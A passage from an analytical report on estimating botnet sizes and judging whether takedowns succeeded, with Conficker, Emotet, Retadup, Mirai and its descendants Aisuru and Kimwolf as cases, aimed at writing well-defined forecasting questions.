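| 1.51 million | Addresses calling a sinkhole (Aben) | 25 January 2009 |
| 1.27 million | Addresses scanning a telescope (Aben) | 25 January 2009 |
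| 200,652 | Addresses in the peer-to-peer network (Prince) | 24 hours in April 2009 |
| 223 million | Addresses calling sinkholes (Asghari and colleagues) | February to December 2009 |

Kaspersky's figure is consistent with the Working Group's, because only the newer versions of Conficker used the peer-to-peer network and most of the infected machines were still running older ones. Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg told Prince that the total was still in the millions. The difference between the 200,652 and the earlier estimate of 9 million for the whole botnet does not show that the worm had almost disappeared, because the smaller figure covers only part of the botnet.

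The 9 million figure is harder to reconcile with the others. The Finnish company F-Secure published a figure nearly as large in January 2009. When a copy of the worm contacted a sinkhole, it sent a count of the other machines it had infected, and F-Secure added up these counts. This method could include machines that never contacted the sinkhole. But it relied on the worm's own counts, and some of the machines included might have been clean by the time F-Secure added them up.

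The Working Group's figure of 4.6 million was a count of addresses. Computerwoche reported that the group acknowledged the true number could be higher or lower, because a home user might have several addresses and many infected machines in a company might share one. Torpig's ratio of addresses to machines would reduce 4.6 million addresses to about 670,000 machines, but that ratio comes from a ten-day count, and a shorter count would need a much smaller correction. Conficker also spread through office networks, where shared addresses would have hidden more infections. A total in the low millions is plausible for spring 2009, but the evidence is not good enough to tell whether it was closer to two million or five.

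The 223 million figure is the least useful estimate of infected machines here, although it comes from the most complete data. It covers most of a year, and a single computer in Germany could have appeared under hundreds of addresses in that time. A forecasting question about whether Conficker would "infect 5 million computers" in 2009 could have resolved either way, depending on which of these sources the resolver used.

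### Doubling time as an alternative to a total

For a worm that scans at random, it can be easier to measure how fast it is growing than how far it has spread. Suppose there are *V* vulnerable machines on the internet, *I* of them already infected, and each infected machine sends *s* scans a second. Any one scan has a chance of (*V* − *I*)/2^32 of reaching a vulnerable machine that the worm has not yet infected. The infected machines together send *sI* scans a second, so the number of new infections per second is:

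*dI/dt* = *sI*(*V* − *I*)/2^32

At first *I* is tiny compared with *V*, so each infected machine produces about *sV*/2^32 new infections a second and the total grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 × 2^32/(*sV*) seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines to infect, and the total levels off at *V*, producing an S-shaped curve.

The standard example of a fast-spreading worm is SQL Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. It fitted into a single packet of data, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. David Moore led the main analysis of the outbreak, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), which found that the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection becomes more than 100 within a minute. Slammer reached over 90% of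 vulnerable machines within about ten minutes.

The equation predicts a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. This prediction uses the same analysis's estimates that each infected machine sent about 4,000 scans a second on average in the early phase and that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines. Since 75,000 is a minimum, the number of vulnerable machines was probably higher, which would shorten the predicted time and bring it closer to the measured one. Growth soon fell below the equation's prediction because the worm's traffic was clogging the networks it needed to spread.

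Conficker was much slower. Aben identified what was probably its first scan of the San Diego telescope at 01:44 on 21 November, and the number of scanning addresses peaked at 114,911 between 17:00 and 18:00. If the outbreak began with one machine, it doubled almost 17 times in about 16 hours, or once every 56 minutes on average. The early doublings must have been quicker, because growth slows before a peak.

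Investigators can measure a doubling time without knowing what share of the infected machines they can detect. If a telescope picks up 1% of them and its count rises from 200 to 400 in ten minutes, the true total has risen from 20,000 to 40,000. If it picks up 5%, the totals are different but the doubling time is the same. The share does have to stay roughly constant, which is a reasonable assumption over a few hours but a poor one over months.

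Measuring the doubling time also requires data from the start of the outbreak. The sinkhole records that Asghari and colleagues used began in February 2009, when infections in countries such as Pakistan and Ukraine were already close to their peak, so they disregarded their growth estimates for those countries. A doubling time doesn't show how large an outbreak will become. A worm whose infections double every minute but that can infect only 500 machines stops spreading after about ten minutes. A forecasting question that uses a doubling time works best if it also sets a modest minimum size for the outbreak.

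### The dispute over Eleven11bot

Investigators disagreed just as widely about a botnet in 2025. On 28 February the networking company Nokia reported that a new botnet, Eleven11bot, had taken over roughly 30,000 devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders, and was using them for denial-of-service attacks. Four days later, according to SecurityWeek, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malware, put the number at about 86,400. The next day GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet scanning, said the true figure was probably below 5,000.

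Shadowserver had scanned the internet for devices that gave a particular reply, which investigators took for a sign of infection. GreyNoise pointed out that ordinary remote-management software for devices with HiSilicon chips gave the same reply, so the scan was finding healthy cameras as well as any infected ones. Shadowserver acknowledged in its *Compromised IoT Report* that this might be so and suspended its reporting on the botnet. The error was in how an infected device was defined, so scanning more often or more thoroughly would not have helped.

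GreyNoise was right about the reply, but its own figure was also an estimate. Another company, Censys, had given it a list of about 1,400 suspect addresses. GreyNoise had recorded activity from 1,042 of them and classified 305 of those as malicious. Cybersecurity Dive reported that GreyNoise based its ceiling of 5,000 on figures for how much of the vulnerable hardware was in use, and that it conceded the total could be higher. Nokia stood by 30,000, saying it had derived the number from attack traffic and checked the devices behind it. Nokia's method at least relied on the devices' behavior. The evidence against 86,400 is strong, but it does not settle the choice between 5,000 and 30,000.

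In August 2025 American prosecutors charged an Oregon man with running Rapper Bot, which they said was also known as the "Eleven Eleven Botnet". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* alleges that it used roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices. This figure doesn't resolve the dispute. If this was the same botnet, GreyNoise's estimate looks too low, but the prosecutors were describing its attacks since April, and botnets can grow quickly. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, the suspect told his partner the day before the raid that he had found 32,000 more devices they could infect.

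The complaint also alleges that the pair deliberately kept the botnet to a moderate size, large enough for powerful attacks but small enough to manage and, they hoped, to avoid detection. If so, its size partly reflected their control over it, and a much larger count might have meant that they were losing control.

Early figures for botnets of household devices have been badly wrong. In 2017 researchers said that malware called Reaper had infected more than a million organisations. Within about a week, KrebsOnSecurity reported the security company Arbor Networks' estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 devices. A forecasting question that resolves on the first widely reported number would often resolve incorrectly.

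### What a usable count has to state

A count can settle a forecasting question only if its method, period and unit are stated. "Conficker infected 4.6 million computers" does not reliably give any of these. "In one hour, 300,000 different IP addresses contacted these sinkholes" gives all three, and anyone with the logs could check it. The second claim is less interesting because most people care about machines, not addresses, but forecasters can agree on what would make it true.

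A count of infected machines also needs a second, independent source. Aben compared the 1.51 million addresses that contacted a Conficker sinkhole on 25 January 2009 with the 1.27 million that scanned the San Diego telescope. Only 580,722 were on both lists, so each list lacked more than half of the addresses on the other. Some infected machines could scan but not reach the sinkhole, some reached it through an intermediary with a different address, and some of the scans came from other malware.

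Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch and check what share of a second catch is marked. About 46% of the telescope's addresses were also in the sinkhole's log. If the sinkhole had recorded the same share of all infected addresses, the total would have been about 3.3 million. That estimate assumes that every address on either list was infected and that each method was equally likely to record any infected address. Neither assumption was true here. Scans from other malware would make the estimate too high. Machines that were online for longer were more likely to appear on both lists, which would make it too low.

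Similar numbers from two organisations may not be independent. Censys selected its Eleven11bot addresses partly by looking for devices that matched Nokia's description, so any mistake in that description would also have affected Censys's count. A question writer could avoid this by requiring different methods as well as different organisations. For example, a question might resolve as "yes" if at least 500,000 addresses contacted a worm's sinkholes within one hour and, on the same day, a telescope run by someone else recorded at least 100,000 addresses scanning in the worm's characteristic pattern.

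## Judging whether a takedown worked: Conficker

If many machines are still infected long after a takedown, the operators may have regained control of the botnet, or they may have lost it and left behind copies that nobody directs. Most copies of Conficker ended up undirected, and the sinkholes they contacted recorded how slowly their number fell.

### A new list of addresses every day

Operators of earlier botnets typically wrote a few dozen fixed domain names into their malware, and defenders learned to block them. Conficker instead used a formula that turned each day's date into a new list of names. Version A, released on 21 November 2008, produced 250 names a day under five top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .com). Version B followed on 29 December with its own formula and eight endings. Infected machines checked the day's names for new code or instructions. Conficker's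 authors could compute the same list, so they needed to register only one name and put an update there.

Defenders could register the domain names too, but that did not let them give orders to infected machines. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology written for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, explains that these machines rejected any code without a valid digital signature. Producing one required a secret key that presumably only the worm's authors had.

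In late February 2009 researchers identified version C, which Microsoft calls D. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 top-level domains, most of them country domains, and each infected machine would try 500 of the names. Version C could also receive updates over a peer-to-peer network, so its creators no longer needed a domain to reach it.

Each machine running version C would try only 1% of the names, so registering one overlooked name would have let the worm's creators reach about 1% of those machines that day. With version B, one overlooked name could have let them reach almost every machine that was online. But version C's 50,000 names were much harder to block than version B's 250. If defenders had blocked 99.8% of version C's list, the creators could have registered the remaining 100 names and reached 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of the machines.

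### How the defenders blocked the names

Researchers worked out the formulas from captured copies of the worm and could then compute the lists in advance. In January 2009 the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 domain names a day, at first with its own money, so the effort looked as fragile as FireEye's had been against Srizbi.

ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and on 3 February many of those involved met at a conference in Atlanta. They included Microsoft, the FBI, researchers from Georgia Tech and Shadowserver, and the three companies that managed .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. At the meeting, they organized their scattered efforts into the Conficker Working Group. The Chinese authorities soon agreed to block the worm's domain names under .cn. Members had expected this agreement to be difficult to get.

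Researchers sent each registry the names that Conficker would generate under that registry's top-level domain. A registry keeps the master list of names under its domain, so it can withhold a name from sale or assign it to the defenders. The Working Group pointed the names it registered at six sinkhole servers. Members also had to investigate names that somebody already owned. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, whose website might have failed under the traffic from millions of infected machines. The airline redirected the address to a sinkhole. Members checked each list again shortly before infected machines were due to use it.

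By 12 February the Working Group had registered every name for the next ten days. Version C then left it less than a month to get help from more than 100 registries, many of which had no formal relationship with ICANN. Most cooperated. Afilias, one of the companies at the Atlanta meeting, had blocked more than 300,000 names by the end of March, according to InternetNews' *Conficker*. Some registries would not act without a court order. Piscitello points out that even a day's delay can defeat the defence when the list changes daily.

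Conficker's creators got past the defenders several times. On 16 February a modified version B appeared that could take updates without contacting a listed domain. Some machines moved to version C on 5 March. More moved after the Working Group failed to register two domain names, on 10 and 17 March, mainly through human error. The Rendon Group elsewhere gives the number of missed names as three. Version B alone had generated about 11,000 names since the start of February, so the defenders could block more than 99.9% of them and still lose machines. In all, Conficker's creators moved nearly a million computers to version C.

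On 1 April the Working Group blocked all of version C's domain names, and nothing happened. A week later the worm's authors used its peer-to-peer network to install version E on machines that had version C. Version E downloaded software for sending spam and a program that frightened people into paying for fake antivirus protection. It deleted itself on 3 May, leaving version C in place.

### How well the blocking worked

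The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. All but one called the effort a success, or a qualified success, at slowing the worm and keeping its authors from using it for a major attack. Members who discussed cleanup used phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched" to describe it. The interviewees were judging their own work, and they reviewed a draft of the report. But The Rendon Group did the research independently, and the Working Group's chair, Rodney Joffe, wrote that the conclusions were not necessarily those of its members.

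Other evidence supports the favourable verdict for versions A and B. The Working Group knew of no domain names that it missed after March 2009, and by the time of the report nobody had seen Conficker's authors send anything new to the machines infected with these versions. Millions of those machines kept contacting the sinkholes.

The evidence for version C is weaker. Its peer-to-peer network still worked after April, so blocked domains cannot explain why its creators stopped using it. Some of those interviewed thought a determined creator would have found a gap in the blocking anyway. Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, relays an explanation from the journalist Mark Bowden, who had read an article in a restricted US government journal. By this account, the creators were criminals whose worm grew far larger than they wanted, and the attention made it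 "too hot to use". The account is third-hand, but it would explain why they left a working channel idle, and it would mean they abandoned part of the botnet while they could still command it.

The Working Group prevented most uses of the botnet, but Conficker's creators did make some use of it. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program. Conficker can hardly account for all of those sales, because the sinkholes recorded only a little over a million addresses from version C that April, so nearly every owner of an infected machine would have had to pay.

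### Copies that nobody could recall

After the blocking began, Conficker's authors still had the key for signing orders, but the defenders controlled the addresses that most of the infected machines contacted. An order to delete the worm would have required both, so neither side could recall versions A and B. Several people inside and outside the Working Group thought an outsider could hijack the botnet, though only with considerable effort.

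Conficker's creators came closer to being able to recall version C. They had shown with version E that they could write code that removed itself, and the peer-to-peer network could have carried a command to delete version C as well. The command would not have reached machines that stayed switched off or affected the millions running older versions.

Those versions kept spreading without orders. In May 2009, Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before. Version B could travel on USB sticks, so people who copied their files to a stick before cleaning a computer often reinfected it when they plugged the stick back in. *Conficker* (Prince, April 2010) reported that Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure considered the worm a "headless botnet".

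The number of addresses infected with version C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, while versions A and B levelled off at about 6 million. By 2011 version C was dead or dying, according to *Two Years After the Conficker Worm, Are We Still At Risk?*, a SecurityWeek article by a member of the Working Group. The worm's creators had kept a way to reach version C and had lost control of the older versions, yet version C disappeared first. The number of surviving copies was therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could command them.

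### Six years of decline

Asghari and colleagues studied what determined how quickly people cleaned their infected machines. Conficker suited the question because its creators had abandoned it and most of the worldwide defensive measures dated from early 2009. Later changes in the number of infections therefore mostly reflected cleanup rather than a contest between attackers and defenders. The researchers had sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and concentrated on 62 countries. To compare large countries with small ones, they divided the average number of IP addresses seen per hour in each country by its number of broadband subscribers.

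They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country's figures. Up to the peak, the number of infections *N* in week *t* follows the S-shaped curve of a worm that is running out of machines to infect:

*N*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *r* is the growth rate, *K* is the level at which growth would stop, and *m* is the week in which infections reach half of *K*. From the peak in week *p*, when infections stand at *H*, they fall by a constant percentage each week:

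*N*(*t*) = *H* × e^(−*γ*(*t* − *p*))

The median country had a *γ* of 0.009. At that rate, e^(−0.468), or about 63%, of infections remain after 52 weeks, a decline of 37% a year, and the number of infections halves roughly every 18 months. The decline was about 23% a year in countries with slow cleanup and more than 50% in the fastest.

The model fits the data closely, explaining at least 95% of the variation over time in every country. Standard epidemic models fitted less well in almost all countries and sometimes gave unstable estimates. The steady decline suggests that owners cleaned or replaced their machines one by one, and that no single event removed a large share of the infected machines. The main exception was China, where the count dropped sharply in late 2010. The researchers suspected that machines there had moved to a newer kind of internet address that the sinkholes could not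 detect.

Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group began blocking domain names. The blocking cut the worm's creators off from most of their botnet, but in many countries the worm kept spreading faster than people removed it. The takedown had achieved its main aim, but it would have looked like a failure to anyone who judged it by the number of infected machines in 2010.

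Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had started national programmes to speed up cleanup. These typically collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers so they could warn their customers, and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in these countries. If the programmes had no effect, a difference as large as the one they observed would still arise by chance about 54% of the time. Only a handful of countries had such programmes, so the test could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

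The programmes targeted consumer internet providers, whose networks held most of the infected machines in these countries, so the researchers ruled out poor targeting as an explanation. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to providers, who may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. That would explain the result, but it would also mean that the programmes had failed to get providers to act. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others soon became infected again.

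Asghari and colleagues measured each country's peak level of Conficker infection relative to its number of Windows XP and Vista users, because the worm could not infect newer versions of Windows. A country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy accounted for 78% of the variation. With development held equal, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which would leave them open to the worm and prevent its automatic removal. This is a plausible cause of the difference, though a comparison of countries cannot prove it.

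In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. The owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than other users to replace or upgrade their computers. The infected machines were also open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole logs over six weeks in late 2014. Shared and changing addresses may have inflated that overlap, but it was still 6% in a day-by-day comparison.

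Nearly a million machines remained infected when the study ended, and DomainTools, an internet security company, reported more than 700,000 almost seven years after the worm appeared. The latest published estimate of the surviving botnet seems to be Bekker's July 2019 figure of up to 500,000 machines. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* cites a larger Trend Micro tally of over 2.5 million infections, but that is a total for the whole of 2017, not an estimate of the botnet's size at one time.

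The 2019 estimate is higher than expected from the earlier rate of decline. At 37% a year, a million infected machines in September 2014 would have fallen to about 105,000 by July 2019. Even at 23% a year, the rate in countries where the decline was slow, only about 285,000 would have remained. Either the decline slowed, perhaps because nobody maintained the last infected machines, or the estimate was too high. The estimate was worded "as many as", so the actual number could have been much lower.

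### Botnets that came back

The Emotet botnet survived because its operators remained active. It spread mainly through malicious email attachments, and criminals paid to install other malware on the machines it infected. In January 2021 police in several countries seized its command servers, and in April they used an update sent through those servers to remove Emotet from infected machines. This worked because Emotet's copies accepted the police update, which nobody could get Conficker's copies to do.

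Emotet returned that November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it. The police had removed most of the old copies, but people who still had the code could build new ones and pay or persuade others to distribute them. Emotet's return was therefore a sign that its operators were in control again. The number of Emotet infections collapsed and then rose again, whereas Conficker's declined gradually for years.

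Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB sticks, is a more recent case and harder to interpret. Law enforcement seized its servers in 2019, according to Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026). Antipov's *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that the operation cleaned 850,000 computers. Seven years later, Retadup is distributing CoffeeLoader, a program that installs other malware, from servers that The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) describes as revived. Kaspersky blocked about 15,000 attempted attacks between January and September 2026, according to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026).

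The revived servers are better evidence than the blocked attempts that someone is commanding at least some copies again, though not necessarily the people who ran the worm in 2019. An outsider can sometimes take over an abandoned botnet by acquiring the addresses its copies contact, much as defenders do when they set up a sinkhole. If that happened here, control of the worm has passed from its creators to someone else.

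### What a persistence test must specify

Unless somebody has seriously tried to remove a program, its survival is not evidence that nobody can recall it. The Conficker Working Group concentrated on blocking domain names and set up a cleanup team only after 1 April 2009. Microsoft had released a removal tool in January, but it did not reach people who never updated their computers. The millions of infections that summer showed mainly that most owners had done nothing. A forecasting question should therefore say what counts as an attempt, such as a removal tool delivered through automatic updates or a deletion command sent from seized servers. An announcement that police have "dismantled" a botnet should not count, because the police may only have cut off its operators.

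The question must also allow enough time for the operators to try to return. Srizbi's operators returned after about two weeks, and Emotet's returned about ten months after the seizure of their servers, so a one-year wait would have covered both. Retadup returned six years after such a wait would have ended. No practical waiting period can rule out a return, so the answer can establish only that nobody had regained command by a stated date.

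The number of machines still infected after a takedown needs to be compared with a baseline, because infections decline even without a special effort. If 100,000 machines were infected at the time of a removal attempt, about 63,000 would still be infected a year later at Conficker's median rate of decline, and 39,000 after two years. A count of 60,000 after one year would therefore suggest that the attempt had achieved little, and 10,000 that it had largely worked. This rate comes from Windows computers that received some automatic cleanup, and people may replace cameras or routers much less often. It also applies only after infections have peaked. If a worm is still spreading, the count can rise even after a takedown has completely cut off its operators.

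Establishing whether anyone still controls the surviving copies is harder. A new version that appears on many machines within a few days is strong evidence that someone does, and researchers can confirm it from captured copies. A lack of new orders is much weaker evidence that no one does, because the operators may be waiting, have lost interest or fear arrest. Investigators can instead check whether orders could still reach the copies. If the copies accept only signed code and defenders control every address the copies contact, the operators cannot reach them. Versions A and B of Conficker came close to that position while the blocking continued, but version C did not, because its peer-to-peer network could still carry orders.

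A question might therefore resolve as "yes" if two conditions hold a year after a named organisation has sent a removal tool or deletion order to the infected machines. The average number of addresses contacting the sinkholes each hour must be at least 60% of its earlier level, and researchers must have shown that the surviving copies have no working way to receive new orders. Versions A and B of Conficker would probably have met both conditions in 2010, although someone would have had to decide whether Microsoft's removal tool counted as a sufficient attempt. Emotet would have failed the second condition in April 2022, because its operators were sending it orders again by then. Without that condition, a large enough resurgence of Emotet could have counted as a loss of control even though its operators had regained control.

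## Counting malware whose source code is public: Mirai

Conficker's versions all seem to have come from the same creators, so investigators could treat them as one botnet. Mirai is harder to count because one of its creators published its source code, and other people soon used it to build their own botnets. To work out how many devices Mirai infected, researchers first have to decide which of the programs behind those botnets still count as Mirai.

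### How Mirai spread

Mirai infected security cameras, video recorders, home routers and similar devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, the main study of the outbreak, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, uses the published code to work out how Mirai spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins, then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If one worked, the infected device sent the other device's address and password to a server belonging to the botnet's operator. A separate program called a loader then logged in and installed Mirai.

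Mirai depended on its operator more than the Morris worm or Conficker did. Its copies found new victims, but the operator's loader infected them, so by Spafford's definition Mirai was not quite a worm. Restarting a device also removed Mirai from it. If the operator had switched off the loader, the botnet could only have shrunk as devices were restarted.

The botnet appeared on 1 August 2016 and infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. In September it hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, roughly twice the largest attack any named victim had previously reported.

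On 30 September, a user called Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hackforums, a forum for hackers. Krebs spotted it a day later, according to Fortune (2016). Anna-senpai claimed to have made enough money and to be leaving because the security industry was paying too much attention. Motherboard suggested that spreading the code might also have been meant to confuse anyone trying to identify its creators. Once many people had the code, finding it on a suspect's computer would prove much less.

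### Rival estimates of its size

Anna-senpai claimed in the same post, which KrebsOnSecurity (2016) quoted, to have controlled as many as 380,000 devices through one login system, Telnet. Anna-senpai added that the number had since fallen to about 300,000 because internet providers were cleaning up. Softpedia reported that researchers had estimated just over 145,000. In October the network company Level 3 put the total at nearly 500,000.

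Antonakakis and colleagues could recognise Mirai more reliably because its scanning code left a signature. Each message it sent in search of victims carried a 32-digit binary number that is normally random, but Mirai set this number equal to the address it was contacting. An ordinary message would match by chance about once in 4.3 billion times. The researchers' network telescope received 370 billion messages between July 2016 and February 2017, so they expected about 86 accidental matches but found 116.2 billion matches.

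Those messages came from 55.4 million addresses. Devices change address, so the researchers counted only the addresses scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure Mirai had between 200,000 and 300,000 infections in September 2016. The count rose to about 600,000 at the end of November, after someone released a variant that exploited a flaw in the remote-management system of many home routers. It fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

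The November variant caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon patched its customers' routers. The patching probably explains much of the drop after the peak. Some other providers seem to have acted too. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had the most in September, fell by 98.5% over the next five months.

Anna-senpai's figure of 380,000 is somewhat above the study's range for September. This may be because an operator can see every device that connects to the command server, including any that stop scanning while they attack. But Mirai's creators also rented out their botnet and had reason to exaggerate its size. The claim of about 300,000 on the day of publication fits the study well. Level 3's figure is harder to reconcile with the study, unless Level 3 was counting over a longer period in which the same devices appeared under several addresses.

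The November peak of 600,000 was the combined size of many botnets, because by then the signature came from every botnet whose operator had kept the code that produced it. It therefore measures something different from the September figures.

### Telling the botnets apart

To tell these botnets apart, Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of Mirai, partly from decoy devices they left open to infection. The samples contained 48 different password lists, because operators had adapted the code to target other kinds of device. The researchers also extracted the command servers' addresses and traced which servers had shared domains or machines. They found 33 groups of servers that shared no infrastructure with one another.

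Lookups of these addresses at one large American internet provider gave a rough idea of each botnet's size. By this measure, the original botnet was the largest in late September and early October, but two newer ones overtook it in mid-October, about two weeks after the source code was published. On 21 October, one of the newer botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others.

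Mirai's operators competed with each other for devices. After infecting a device, Mirai removed competing malware, including other versions of Mirai, and 47 of the 484 command-server addresses in the study were targets of Mirai attacks. This competition may explain why publishing the source code multiplied the botnets without causing a lasting rise in infections. Fewer devices were infected in February 2017 than before the code was published.

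The 33 groups of servers may not correspond to 33 operators, because one person could run several separate sets of servers. Some groups attacked the same victims, which suggested a common operator. When the researchers grouped the servers by the attacks each had ordered, they got 93 groups.

*Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) drew on more than 32,000 samples collected since August 2016. One variant usually accounts for several samples, because operators build the same code separately for each type of processor. Researchers typically classified samples by a name that the operator had written into the program, such as JOSHO or OWARI in place of the default MIRAI. Liu and Wang considered this too crude, so they combined the name with the key used to hide the program's settings, which produced 92 groups. When they sorted the samples by attack methods, they found 126 combinations.

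Counting botnets by name could give too many or too few. Samples called Cult, OWARI and JOSHO had the same key, similar settings and the same command server, so one person or group had probably made all three. Samples called MASUTA, by contrast, had four different keys and 25 combinations of attack methods.

Some OWARI samples received commands from 12 servers but downloaded files from only one. Liu and Wang thought that either one group ran all the servers or the variant's author had hidden a back door in code that other people were using. If there was a back door, the author still had some control over botnets that appeared to belong to others.

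### Three ways to count the same botnets

Suppose investigators find four botnets on the same day and want to know how many devices are infected with Mirai.

| Botnet | Devices | Operator | Code | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | Mirai's author | Published code, unchanged | Guesses factory passwords and floods websites |
| B | 30,000 | A stranger | Published code with new passwords | Same as A |
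| C | 20,000 | A second stranger | Mirai's attack code inside a new program | Exploits software flaws and mostly relays other criminals' traffic |
| D | 10,000 | A third stranger | Written from scratch | Same as A |

Counting by shared code gives 90,000 devices, because A, B and C all contain part of the original. Counting by behaviour gives 80,000, from A, B and D. Counting by operator gives 40,000, because Mirai's author runs only A. If the police arrested the author and B's operator took over every device in A, the count by operator would fall to zero and the other two counts would not change.

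Anyone with a sample can check it for code shared with Mirai, but someone has to decide how much shared code is enough to count it as Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues accepted a sample from their decoys if it contained any of a set of text strings from the original release. Liu and Wang were stricter about Hajime and Reaper, two botnets that they said had only borrowed ideas or code from Mirai.

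*New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes Evooo1Bot, a botnet discovered in 2026, as based on Mirai. The security company Fortinet, whose analysis appears in ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), calls it a previously unreported family that reuses Mirai's attack code. The two descriptions do not conflict over what the program contains, but a researcher counting Mirai infections would include Evooo1Bot under the first and might leave it out under the second.

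Behaviour is easier to observe from outside, but it is weaker evidence of which program is responsible. About 96% of the addresses in samples from the September attacks on Krebs's website had also been scanning with Mirai's signature. For the attack on Dyn, the figure was 71%, so other malware may have taken part. Counting operators is most relevant to control, but it is also hardest, because operators hide and their command servers are an imperfect guide to their number.

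### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Mirai's code is still in wide use. The security company Zscaler found that 92.9% of the different malware files in attacks on its customers' connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026 were Mirai (Pogorelec, 2026, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*). This figure counts files, so it doesn't show what share of infected devices had Mirai.

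KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Aisuru, a botnet descended from the code Anna-senpai published, had infected about 300,000 devices by autumn 2025. XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* relays an anonymous source's account of Aisuru's three operators, in which one wrote the software, one found flaws to exploit and one handled sales. In April 2025 they broke into a server that supplied updates for Totolink routers, and the botnet quickly passed 100,000 devices. The operators were not ready for so many and had to work overtime to spread the traffic across their command servers. XLab could not confirm who they were, but its own records matched the source's account of the attacks. If the account is right, the operators kept control of Aisuru even though it grew faster than they had planned.

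It is less clear whether Kimwolf, the botnet of Android TV boxes, should count as Mirai. XLab believes Aisuru's operators first reused Aisuru's code on Android devices, then designed Kimwolf because security products were detecting the older program too often. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) calls Kimwolf an Aisuru variant. Kimwolf could be included as a variant of a Mirai variant, or excluded if the redesign made it a new program. Including it would add more than 1.8 million devices to Mirai's total by XLab's estimate, or more than 2 million by the figure KrebsOnSecurity gave in January 2026.

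A count by operator would treat Aisuru and Kimwolf as one botnet. XLab found that apps carrying Aisuru and apps carrying Kimwolf were signed with the same unusual certificate, and it also found a script that linked the two. It thought it unlikely that someone else had bought or stolen Aisuru's code, because new Aisuru samples still reported to a server that the Aisuru group had used before.

Counting botnets by behaviour is also difficult here. Cloudflare credited Aisuru with more than 3,300 very large attacks in 2025, but XLab suspects that Kimwolf took part in many of them or even led them. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports allegations that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf more than 25,000, so Aisuru, the smaller botnet, was apparently much busier. Yet XLab recorded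 1.7 billion commands from Kimwolf in three days of November 2025. The two Kimwolf figures are so far apart that they can hardly refer to the same unit, and XLab may have counted every address under attack separately.

On 19 March 2026 American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rivals, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

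Removing a botnet's operator can let someone else take over its devices. After American authorities seized Rapper Bot's command servers in August 2025, Aisuru's operators moved quickly to take over the vulnerable devices Rapper Bot had controlled. Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that even a cleaned device would generally be infected again within minutes of going back online.

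### Did Mirai's creators lose control?

Once Mirai's source code was published, its creators could not withdraw it, choose who used it or enforce the limits they had written into it. The original program avoided scanning about 340 million addresses, including some belonging to the US Department of Defense, but at least one later operator deleted the department from the list. Other people have changed more basic features. Restarting a device removed the original program, but Nozomi Networks' *Tengu* describes a descendant that can persist on a device. AI developers who let anyone download a model's weights similarly cannot take back the copies.

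But Anna-senpai gave up this control on purpose, and doing so did not make any running copy harder to command. Each botnet still had an operator who could send it orders and could stop its growth by switching off the loader. Operators have also worked hard to keep that power. Kimwolf's devices accept only orders with a valid digital signature, and in December 2025, after several takedowns, its operators began publishing the location of their command server in a blockchain record that no company could delete. They kept control of the botnet when they moved to new servers that month, so the number of addresses contacting XLab's sinkhole fell from a peak of 1.83 million to around 200,000 a day.

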